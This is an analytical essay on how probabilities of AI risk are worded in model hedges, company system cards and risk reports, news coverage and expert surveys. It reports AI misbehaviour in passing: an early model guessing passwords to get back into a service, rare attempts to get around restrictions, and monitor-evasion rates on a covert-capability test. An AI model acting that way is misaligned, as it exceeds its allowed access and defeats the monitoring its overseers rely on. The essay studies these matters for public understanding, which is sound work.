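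If this also happens with forecasts, a model that assigns AI catastrophe a low probability will tend to understate the worry of a researcher who calls it "likely", and a model that assigns it a high probability will tend to overstate the worry of one who calls it "possible". Readers who use different models could then get different accounts of the same expert's view. Statements about catastrophe are harder to test than the ones Belem and colleagues used, because nobody yet knows which are true, but the effect depends on the probability the model assigns to a statement, whether or not that probability is accurate.

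Models also use probability words about their own answers, but these words are a poor guide to whether the answers are correct. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer science questions with hedges in its replies, then worked out which number for each hedge best predicted whether the answer was correct. The number for "very likely" was about 36%, compared with 85% for human readers. The 36% measures how often the model was right when it used the phrase, not how it would interpret the phrase in somebody else's writing. It is also a rough estimate, since three different phrases got exactly the same value, probably because the model rarely used them.

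In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared models' hedges with how consistently the models gave the same answer when asked again. On a scale where 1 means the hedges match this consistency perfectly and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it, three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised their scores to between 0.55 and 0.59. After training on examples with suitable hedges, the best model scored 0.79, so training can at least partly correct the mismatch.

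A person who relies on a model's summary of an AI risk report can avoid much of this by asking the model to quote the author's likelihood phrases and numbers, and to include any scale the author used. The summary will be no clearer than the report, but if the author wrote "possible" and gave no number, the reader will know that the odds were left open and can ask the author about them.

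## How likelihood is stated in AI reports and public debate

AI companies also use probability words to describe the dangers of their models. When Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's test results and possible risks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is roughly the risk of serious harm from AI that acts against its developers' intentions. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company rated this risk as "low".

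The risk rating is worse in Opus 5.5's card than in Opus 5's because it covers the risk from Anthropic's models in general, and the company raised it between the two releases, in its *Risk Report* (2026) of August. A reader who compared the two cards could easily take the change to mean that the newer model was more dangerous, although its test results had improved. Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, which tests a model in thousands of simulated scenarios, and it reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far.

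### What the ratings refer to

In the alignment section of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic doesn't give a probability for "very low" or say where "very low" ends and "low" begins. The same card does give numbers for things Anthropic can measure. It puts Opus 5 at 162.1 on an index of general capability, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and reports that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. Anthropic has no record of AI catastrophes to count, so its "very low" rating depends on judgement, and readers at least need to know what the company was judging.

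Anthropic's two ratings are for different events. In July, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" substantially enabled by its models' misaligned actions as "very low". In September, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm" from misalignment as "low". Every catastrophe is significantly harmful, but a significant harm such as a bank theft might not be catastrophic, so a catastrophe cannot be the more probable of the two. Taken literally, the change in rating is therefore a bigger increase than it seems. Anthropic probably didn't intend this distinction, but anyone converting the two ratings into numbers would have to decide whether to ignore it.

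None of these descriptions has a time limit either, so readers can't tell whether a rating covers the next month or the next decade.

"Low" also describes more than one quantity. In the headings of its August report, Anthropic rates the *risk* from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and also the *expected harm* from misalignment it already knows about. Expected harm normally means the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people would mean eight million expected deaths, which is not low. Low expected harm is easier to believe when the known problems are minor, as when an early version of Opus 5 that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

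### The same phrase for different levels of risk

Anthropic used "very low" for more than one level of risk before dropping the phrase. In February 2026, it rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, again rated the risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

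The comparisons are useful because they show which way the risk has moved, but they don't show how far. Anthropic could have used the same sentence whether the risk had doubled from 0.01% or risen tenfold from 0.1%. Readers who follow several such reports can't add up the increases, so they can't tell how close the company is to changing the word it uses for the risk.

The two ratings are also easy to mix up. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. In August, a change from "very low" to "low" was news. If the rating had been a number, a careful reader might have spotted the mistake by checking it against a calculation, but a reader given only a word could do little more than notice that another part of the document used a different one.

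### More risk or more doubt?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains the August change. Anthropic had raised the rating to reflect "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, but it believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation" for the models the report covered. The company therefore expressed lower confidence in its assessment by changing its word for the size of the risk.

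This can be reasonable, because a very small probability has much more room to rise than to fall, so doubt about it usually pushes it up. Suppose an analyst has a safety argument that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. Her overall credence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. If an embarrassing incident then raises her doubt about the argument from 10% to 30%, her credence rises to about 1.6%, even though the argument still supports 0.1% and she still thinks it is probably right.

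Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern, but it also fits a simpler one, in which the company kept the same credence and chose a more worrying word as a precaution, in case its critics were right. A government would want to know which happened, because a near tripling of Anthropic's credence would be a reason to reconsider rules based on the earlier figure. If Anthropic was only being cautious, the government might learn more by asking what investigation could remove the doubt.

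The company treated doubt differently in different parts of the August report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction", because the best tests of this ability had become too easy. This rating concerns AI that could dramatically speed up scientific work, including work on AI itself. So when its confidence fell, the company changed its word for misalignment but kept the same word for automated research. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as a larger margin of safety for automated research, but the words alone don't show it.

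Anthropic sometimes states its doubt separately, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend. In the September card, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and added that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". The same card gives more detail about the evidence behind findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR used scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own over ten business days. It concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR gave no percentage for "likely", but readers can use the evidence it described to decide how far to trust the conclusion.

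Anthropic also ties one of its judgements about automated research to a result that could count against it. It tests models on CoBench, a set of real problems that its engineers had solved, and thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model can't replace them, though a higher one wouldn't prove that it can, since Anthropic says the true requirement might be much higher. Outsiders can argue about the score and the threshold, which are more definite than the word "low".

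### How "somewhat unlikely" becomes "very unlikely"

The August rating is the conclusion of a long argument, and most of the steps have probability words of their own. One step is the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". This means, roughly, that Anthropic's models probably don't have a serious and widespread conflict with their developers' intentions that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence:

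| Line of evidence | What it suggests about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the four conclusions is as strong as "very unlikely". Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but its strength depends on whether they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what a reader who started at 50% would believe after seeing only that piece of evidence. If all four are independent, multiplying the odds takes her to about 2%. If they all rely on the same assumption, such as that a badly misaligned model would eventually do something suspicious, the four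 may be little better than one, and she should stay close to 20%.

Anthropic describes the supporting claims as "convergent", and the four lines of evidence do come from different kinds of work. But the first and last could share a weakness if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anyone who disputes the "very unlikely" would do well to ask how much the four lines of evidence have in common, since two people could agree on every word in the table and still hold credences of 2% and 20%.

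Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if this kind of misalignment exists. A reader might use the American intelligence scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The risk of catastrophe from this source could then be as high as 2% to 8%, which most people would probably not call low. Anthropic doesn't have to follow that scale, and it presumably has much smaller numbers in mind. But the reader has to guess this from the overall rating, which the argument is supposed to support.

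A word can also stay the same while the measurements behind it change. Anthropic claims its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably couldn't do much harm undetected. On LinuxArena, one of its tests of this ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile switched its main monitoring to a stronger model. Mythos Preview had escaped detection by the older monitor in up to 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 escaped detection by the stronger one in 22% of attempts in one setting and about 14% in another.

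Anthropic concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker. That seems defensible if the monitoring has kept up, though a sceptic could point to the 22%. If Anthropic had published only the word "unlikely" and not the figures, nobody outside the company could have known that anything had changed.

### "Cannot rule out"

Companies also describe a danger by saying what their evidence does not rule out. In August 2026, OpenAI stated that it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had a Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the company's classification. In September, it designated the model Critical.

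The August phrase is compatible with almost any probability because of how a company rules a capability out. Anthropic used to give its models research tasks that any model capable of greatly speeding up AI research would probably have to pass. If a model failed, the company could be confident that it lacked this dangerous ability. By July, Opus 5 was exceeding the highest human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, yet it still did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers in their daily work. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tasks to rule out the ability, but passing them didn't show that the model was dangerous either.

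Suppose testers start with a 10% credence that a model has a dangerous capability, and that every model with the capability would pass their test. If only 5% of models without it would pass, a pass should raise their credence to about 69%. If 90% would pass, their credence should rise only to 11%. The testers can truthfully write "we cannot rule it out" in both cases. Readers can infer from the phrase that the model passed, but they also need to know how often a model without the capability would pass.

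OpenAI's September decision doesn't reveal what probability it had in mind in August. It might have had a credence of 15% and then found new evidence, or had a credence of 90% and been waiting for confirmation. The designation presumably surprised people who had read "cannot rule out" as routine legal caution more than people who had read it as a warning. Neither group had misread the sentence, because it didn't say how likely the risk was.

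When an AI company says it can't be sure whether its models are dangerous, the statement is more useful as an explanation of what the company will do than as an estimate of probability. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It "conservatively" treats them as if they could, and applies the matching safeguards. Because the harm would be so great, this policy makes sense even at a fairly low probability, so outsiders can't infer the company's credence from its precautions.

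### How other people retell the risk

The August report shows how the same judgement can give readers quite different impressions. On the day of its release, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the increase. The article explained that Anthropic still considered the most serious risks low, "but not as low as the last time", and had cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The headline fairly summarises a change from "very low" to "low", but someone who saw only the headline would not know that Anthropic still rated these risks low, or that its stated reason for the change was greater uncertainty.

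In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called the same document "a moderately positive update overall", on the assumption that Anthropic was not hiding the worst of what it knew. He found some of the new information alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. This is consistent with Axios, because even though the company had raised its rating, a reader who had already assumed things were worse could still find the details reassuring. If one person says only that the report made them "more worried" and another says "less worried", they may have started from different credences and might now hold the same one.

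Accounts can also differ because one reporter emphasises when something might happen and another whether it will. In September 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems dramatically speed up AI progress by improving AI themselves. The Brazilian magazine Exame made this sound near, while Axios presented it as far from certain. Both can be right, since someone might put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30% and also think that, if it comes, it will probably come within a few years. Depending on which article they read, readers could think she expects an imminent explosion or doubts that one will happen. To recover her view, they would need the probability that it happens by a particular date.

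Numbers need interpretation too. Lina Khan saw her p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was far too high to be optimistic. They may disagree partly because they are comparing it with different estimates, since 15% is low compared with some estimates in this debate but high compared with the superforecasters'.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two officials could both have a credence of 15% in catastrophe, and one might feel relieved that survival is likely while the other thinks no government should allow such a risk. More precise probabilities would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the probability. The word "low" in a system card can hide the same disagreement. A company that shared Khan's standard could honestly describe a 15% risk as "low", while a reader who shared Narayanan and Kapoor's would take the word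 to mean a far smaller risk.

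## Surveys of experts and how question wording changes the numbers

The way a question is asked also affects the number a person gives. In a test published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it gave examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*.

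One of the examples was death by lightning, with a chance of 1 in 300,000. Someone who answers 5% is rating extinction 15,000 times as likely as that, while someone who answers 1 in 15 million is rating it one-fiftieth as likely.

### Percentages and odds

The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the institute's 2022 tournament, one reader suspects the examples, because a list of tiny probabilities would lower people's answers. Another expects the format to have much the same effect with hardly any examples. People mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events with a chance between 5% and 95%.

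On either explanation, many respondents probably had no number in mind beforehand. They may have felt only that extinction was very unlikely, and relied on the question for a way to express that. If so, neither median is their real credence, and a newspaper could truthfully report either that the public is seriously worried about extinction or that it hardly worries at all.

This would matter more if it were also true of AI researchers, because governments and journalists often quote their percentages. A commenter on the tournament post wonders whether the experts' median could just as easily have been 1 in 50,000. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), on the methods of a large survey of researchers, gives several reasons to doubt it. Someone who believed 0.0001% but wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding cannot explain a median of 5%. Many researchers also gave much higher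 figures, which are unlikely to be failed attempts to express a tiny probability. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not.

The first two points address rounding, but people may still form their answer only after seeing the format. The third is stronger, though people who have spent years discussing AI risk in percentages may have become used to them. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect. One of the institute's own researchers, replying to Bouchard, considers it a difficulty specific to measuring very low probabilities rather than a typical effect of wording. The obvious test is to give AI researchers both versions.

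### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The researchers used two versions of a question about when machines would be able to do all human work. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, they told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

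The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the forecast puts it 69 years later. The researchers received randomly assigned questions, so differences in optimism between the groups are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

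Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the task version included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People given the occupation version first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. A researcher who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date. Some people may also think an occupation involves more than its tasks, and a member of the LEAP team told Bouchard that people reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent.

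The surveys also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examines the individual answers and reports the medians for each version.

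| Median answer in the 2023 survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks chose one 20 years away. Those asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%, and gave 50% only for 40 years. In Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts, asking for probabilities instead of years doubles the time to a 50% chance, from 17 to 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks can add to this effect. A journalist could report that AI could take over all work in about 20 years, using the first group's answers about tasks, or that the chance of this is 2%, using the second group's answers about occupations.

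Writers quote the survey's figures for tasks more often than those for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date or probability for either event. Six of those gave only the figures for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the figures for occupations. Adamczewski thinks the survey should have a single headline result that combines the two versions, because readers will otherwise pick the one that suits them. This would stop selective quotation, but it would also hide how heavily experts' answers depend on one word.

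Wording matters less when comparing surveys that used the same questions. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The most recent survey took place in December 2024, though AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that survey's dates are 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so the researchers very probably expect faster progress than they used to. It is much less clear when they expect that progress to be complete, because the two dates are still 56 years apart.

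Answers to similar questions about an intelligence explosion are also easy to misreport. Grace and colleagues described an argument that once AI did nearly all research, it would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41–60%)". When they asked how likely a dramatic increase in the rate of progress was within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median was 20%. These answers are consistent if people expect the explosion to take three or four years, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a different idea of how soon researchers think it would happen, depending on which one it was.

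### What the extinction figures include

In the survey's best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median was 5%. Two other groups answered narrower versions, one limited to catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI and the other to catastrophes within the next 100 years. The median for one of these versions was 10%. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so one person couldn't coherently give both medians as answers.

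The medians probably exaggerate the inconsistency. If most people answer in round numbers, a small change in their answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question rose to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the combined median there. A fairly small group of people moving from 5% to 10% could have doubled the median, even if most researchers' answers stayed the same.

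The 2024 mean for the general question was even higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very large numbers. About a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. A speaker can make researchers sound more worried by quoting the mean instead of the median.

Nobody can say how much of any of these figures is for extinction alone, because the question also covers the loss of human power. AI Impacts included that loss because it too would effectively end humanity's control of its future. It concedes that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written answers. The claim that "experts see a 10% chance of human extinction" is therefore wrong, even if the number is quoted correctly.

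Questions about worry give yet another impression. In the same survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said this about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, Portfolio reports, 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still think first of deepfakes because they already exist.

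### Who answers

Critics have also questioned whether the people who respond are typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for it took part. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were about 760 people, equal to less than 4% of the addresses.

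Worried researchers would seriously skew the results if they were much more likely to take part, but AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that they did not determine the 2023 result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm.

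Researchers who consider such forecasts worthless may instead ignore the survey, and this is harder to rule out. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only twelve did, too few to draw conclusions from, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Other biases may make the risk figures too low. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts uses to find participants.

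### LEAP's "rapid" scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing panel every month and, where possible, asks questions that it can later score. According to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, confused two kinds of percentage, an easy mistake even for specialists in forecasting.

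The panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The report and the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, both stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the 23% was a predicted share of votes, because the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had taken place.

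Suppose a panellist has a credence of 20% in rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Her expected share, 26%, is higher than her credence, 20%. She thinks the actual share will be about 90% or about 10%, and that 10% is four times as likely. So the same beliefs could lead her to answer 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on whether she gives the most likely share, her credence or the expected share.

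The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. A forecaster does best to give the expected share, 26%, if the penalty is the square of the error, and 10% if the penalty is the size of the error. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, says that the institute used squared error. But titotal doubts that anyone would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey, after three and a half pages of scenarios and with no reminder of the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

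Even if every panellist had correctly given an expected share, a reader could not work out a panellist's credence from it without knowing what that panellist thought of the panel. The table shows four people who would all answer 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Credence in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
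| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |

Only the first person, who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, has a credence equal to the answer. Bouchard gives the example of asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them would agree on whether it had, so someone who thought an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone at 49% might answer 0%. The expected shares would be 51% and 49%, but few people would think of giving them.

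Bouchard had first objected that the report left out the words "best matching". Panellists had to choose one of three scenarios, so a person who expected AI to stagnate had to choose "slow", although that scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. A vote for "slow" doesn't mean the voter expects what it describes. Bouchard also suspects that such an ambitious "slow" scenario pushed people towards expecting more progress. The LEAP team member who replied said that some respondents instead thought the slow scenario had already happened. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

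The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario best describes what happened. A direct question would then have no clear resolution, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, of the institute, also argued that if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, his forecast of the other experts' answers is more useful than his own opinion, and researchers can reward him if that forecast is accurate. But titotal replied that researchers can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from his view of the panel based on a single answer. A person who predicts an even split might think rapid progress is 50% likely, or might think the panel will vote at random.

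In early December the institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the question, and Karger pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the whole survey over one of its eighteen questions. But the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the announcement had featured its result. titotal's solution seems right. The institute would ask people directly how likely rapid progress is, to learn what they believe about AI, and then ask a second question that it can score, to test their skill.

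### AGI by 2050

In April and May 2026, LEAP also asked its panel when AGI will arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened. This avoids part of the earlier problem because panellists were estimating the chance of a majority rather than the size of a vote, but the result still depends on what they think of the panel's judgement.

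Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, with 2050 as the median year if it did. The heading above this result gives 2050 as the median forecast without the condition. The text below the heading includes it, but someone who read only the heading could easily conclude that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050.

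The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same adjustment turns their conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 into overall chances of about 20% and 60%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, but their conditional median year was 2047, so their overall chance is about 40% by 2047.

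The 40% is approximate, because the median of one answer multiplied by the median of another need not equal the median of the products. Suppose there are three experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The first two medians are the same as LEAP's, but the median overall chance is 25%. It could have been 50% if A, B and C had given the same six numbers in other combinations. The median overall chance is exactly 40% if the experts who are surest that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That pattern is plausible, so 40% is probably a reasonable estimate, but the institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

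The surveys can seem to support several dates for much the same event. The AI Impacts figures are 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, while LEAP's experts point to the late 2050s for non-physical work. LEAP's date is hard to compare with the other two, even allowing for its exclusion of physical labour, because the two surveys had different respondents, were run more than a year apart, and LEAP also required most of the panel to agree that AGI had arrived. Someone who says "experts expect AGI in 2042" and someone who says "experts expect it in the late 2050s" may both be quoting accurately and have no disagreement that better evidence about AI could settle.

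### Disagreement within and between experts

A median date doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much experts disagree. LEAP's typical expert thinks that, if AGI comes this century, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2039 and a 25% chance it will come after 2065. Experts also disagree very widely. When Adamczewski combined the AI Impacts questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048, but a quarter of experts put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

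Combined forecasts can hide this disagreement. Grace and colleagues' graphs include a 95% confidence interval around the average forecast, and the interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They explain that the average became more precise because more people responded, which doesn't mean that researchers agreed more. Adamczewski calculates that an interval containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire graph. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers form large clusters near zero and near 100%, so hardly anyone's answer is close to an average in the middle.

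The method of averaging also matters, especially for small probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. Lowering the first answer tenfold, to 0.1%, only reduces the average to about 5%. Multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root instead gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method gives more weight to people who are very sure that an event won't happen, so whether it improves the estimate depends on whether their confidence is justified. Adamczewski could not use it for the AI Impacts data because many people had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would have decided the result.

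Individuals' answers also change more than the group average. In 2025, and again nine months later in 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average among experts who answered both times rose by only 0.2 of a level. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some had presumably learned something in between, while others may just have answered a difficult question differently on another day.

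Part of the apparent disagreement between experts may therefore come from unstable answers, and part from the different wordings that the AI Impacts surveys gave to different people. Adamczewski notes that a purist might describe expert opinion as undefined or unstable rather than divided. But the differences are too large for instability and wording to explain entirely. When researchers were all asked the same question, how likely machines were to do every task within 20 years, about one in seven gave 4% or less and about as many gave 75% or more.

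## Studies in which people who disagree exchange arguments

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute had people with very different views argue with each other for months and checked whether their credences moved closer together. According to a post by Hadshar and the institute, the 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI and others on different dangers, such as engineered diseases. From June to October 2022, the forecasters predicted many kinds of catastrophe in four stages, first alone and later in teams, and the institute gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

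*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and AI experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

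They would find this puzzling if the participants had been using Bayes' rule to weigh clues about the distant future. They think it fits better with people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when the outcome won't be known in time to embarrass them. They note that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first point is weak evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to give extreme forecasts for 2025. Careful reasoners can also continue to disagree if they interpret the evidence differently, as the two doctors did. The second point is harder to reconcile with careful reasoning, because the other participants' forecasts were facts, and the worried participants got them wrong.

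Some readers suspected that participants had never properly considered the arguments. Scott Alexander thought many of them had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause extinction, and doubted that they could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another saw his team's discussions dwindle.

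### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

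For the sceptical group, the institute chose eleven XPT participants who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

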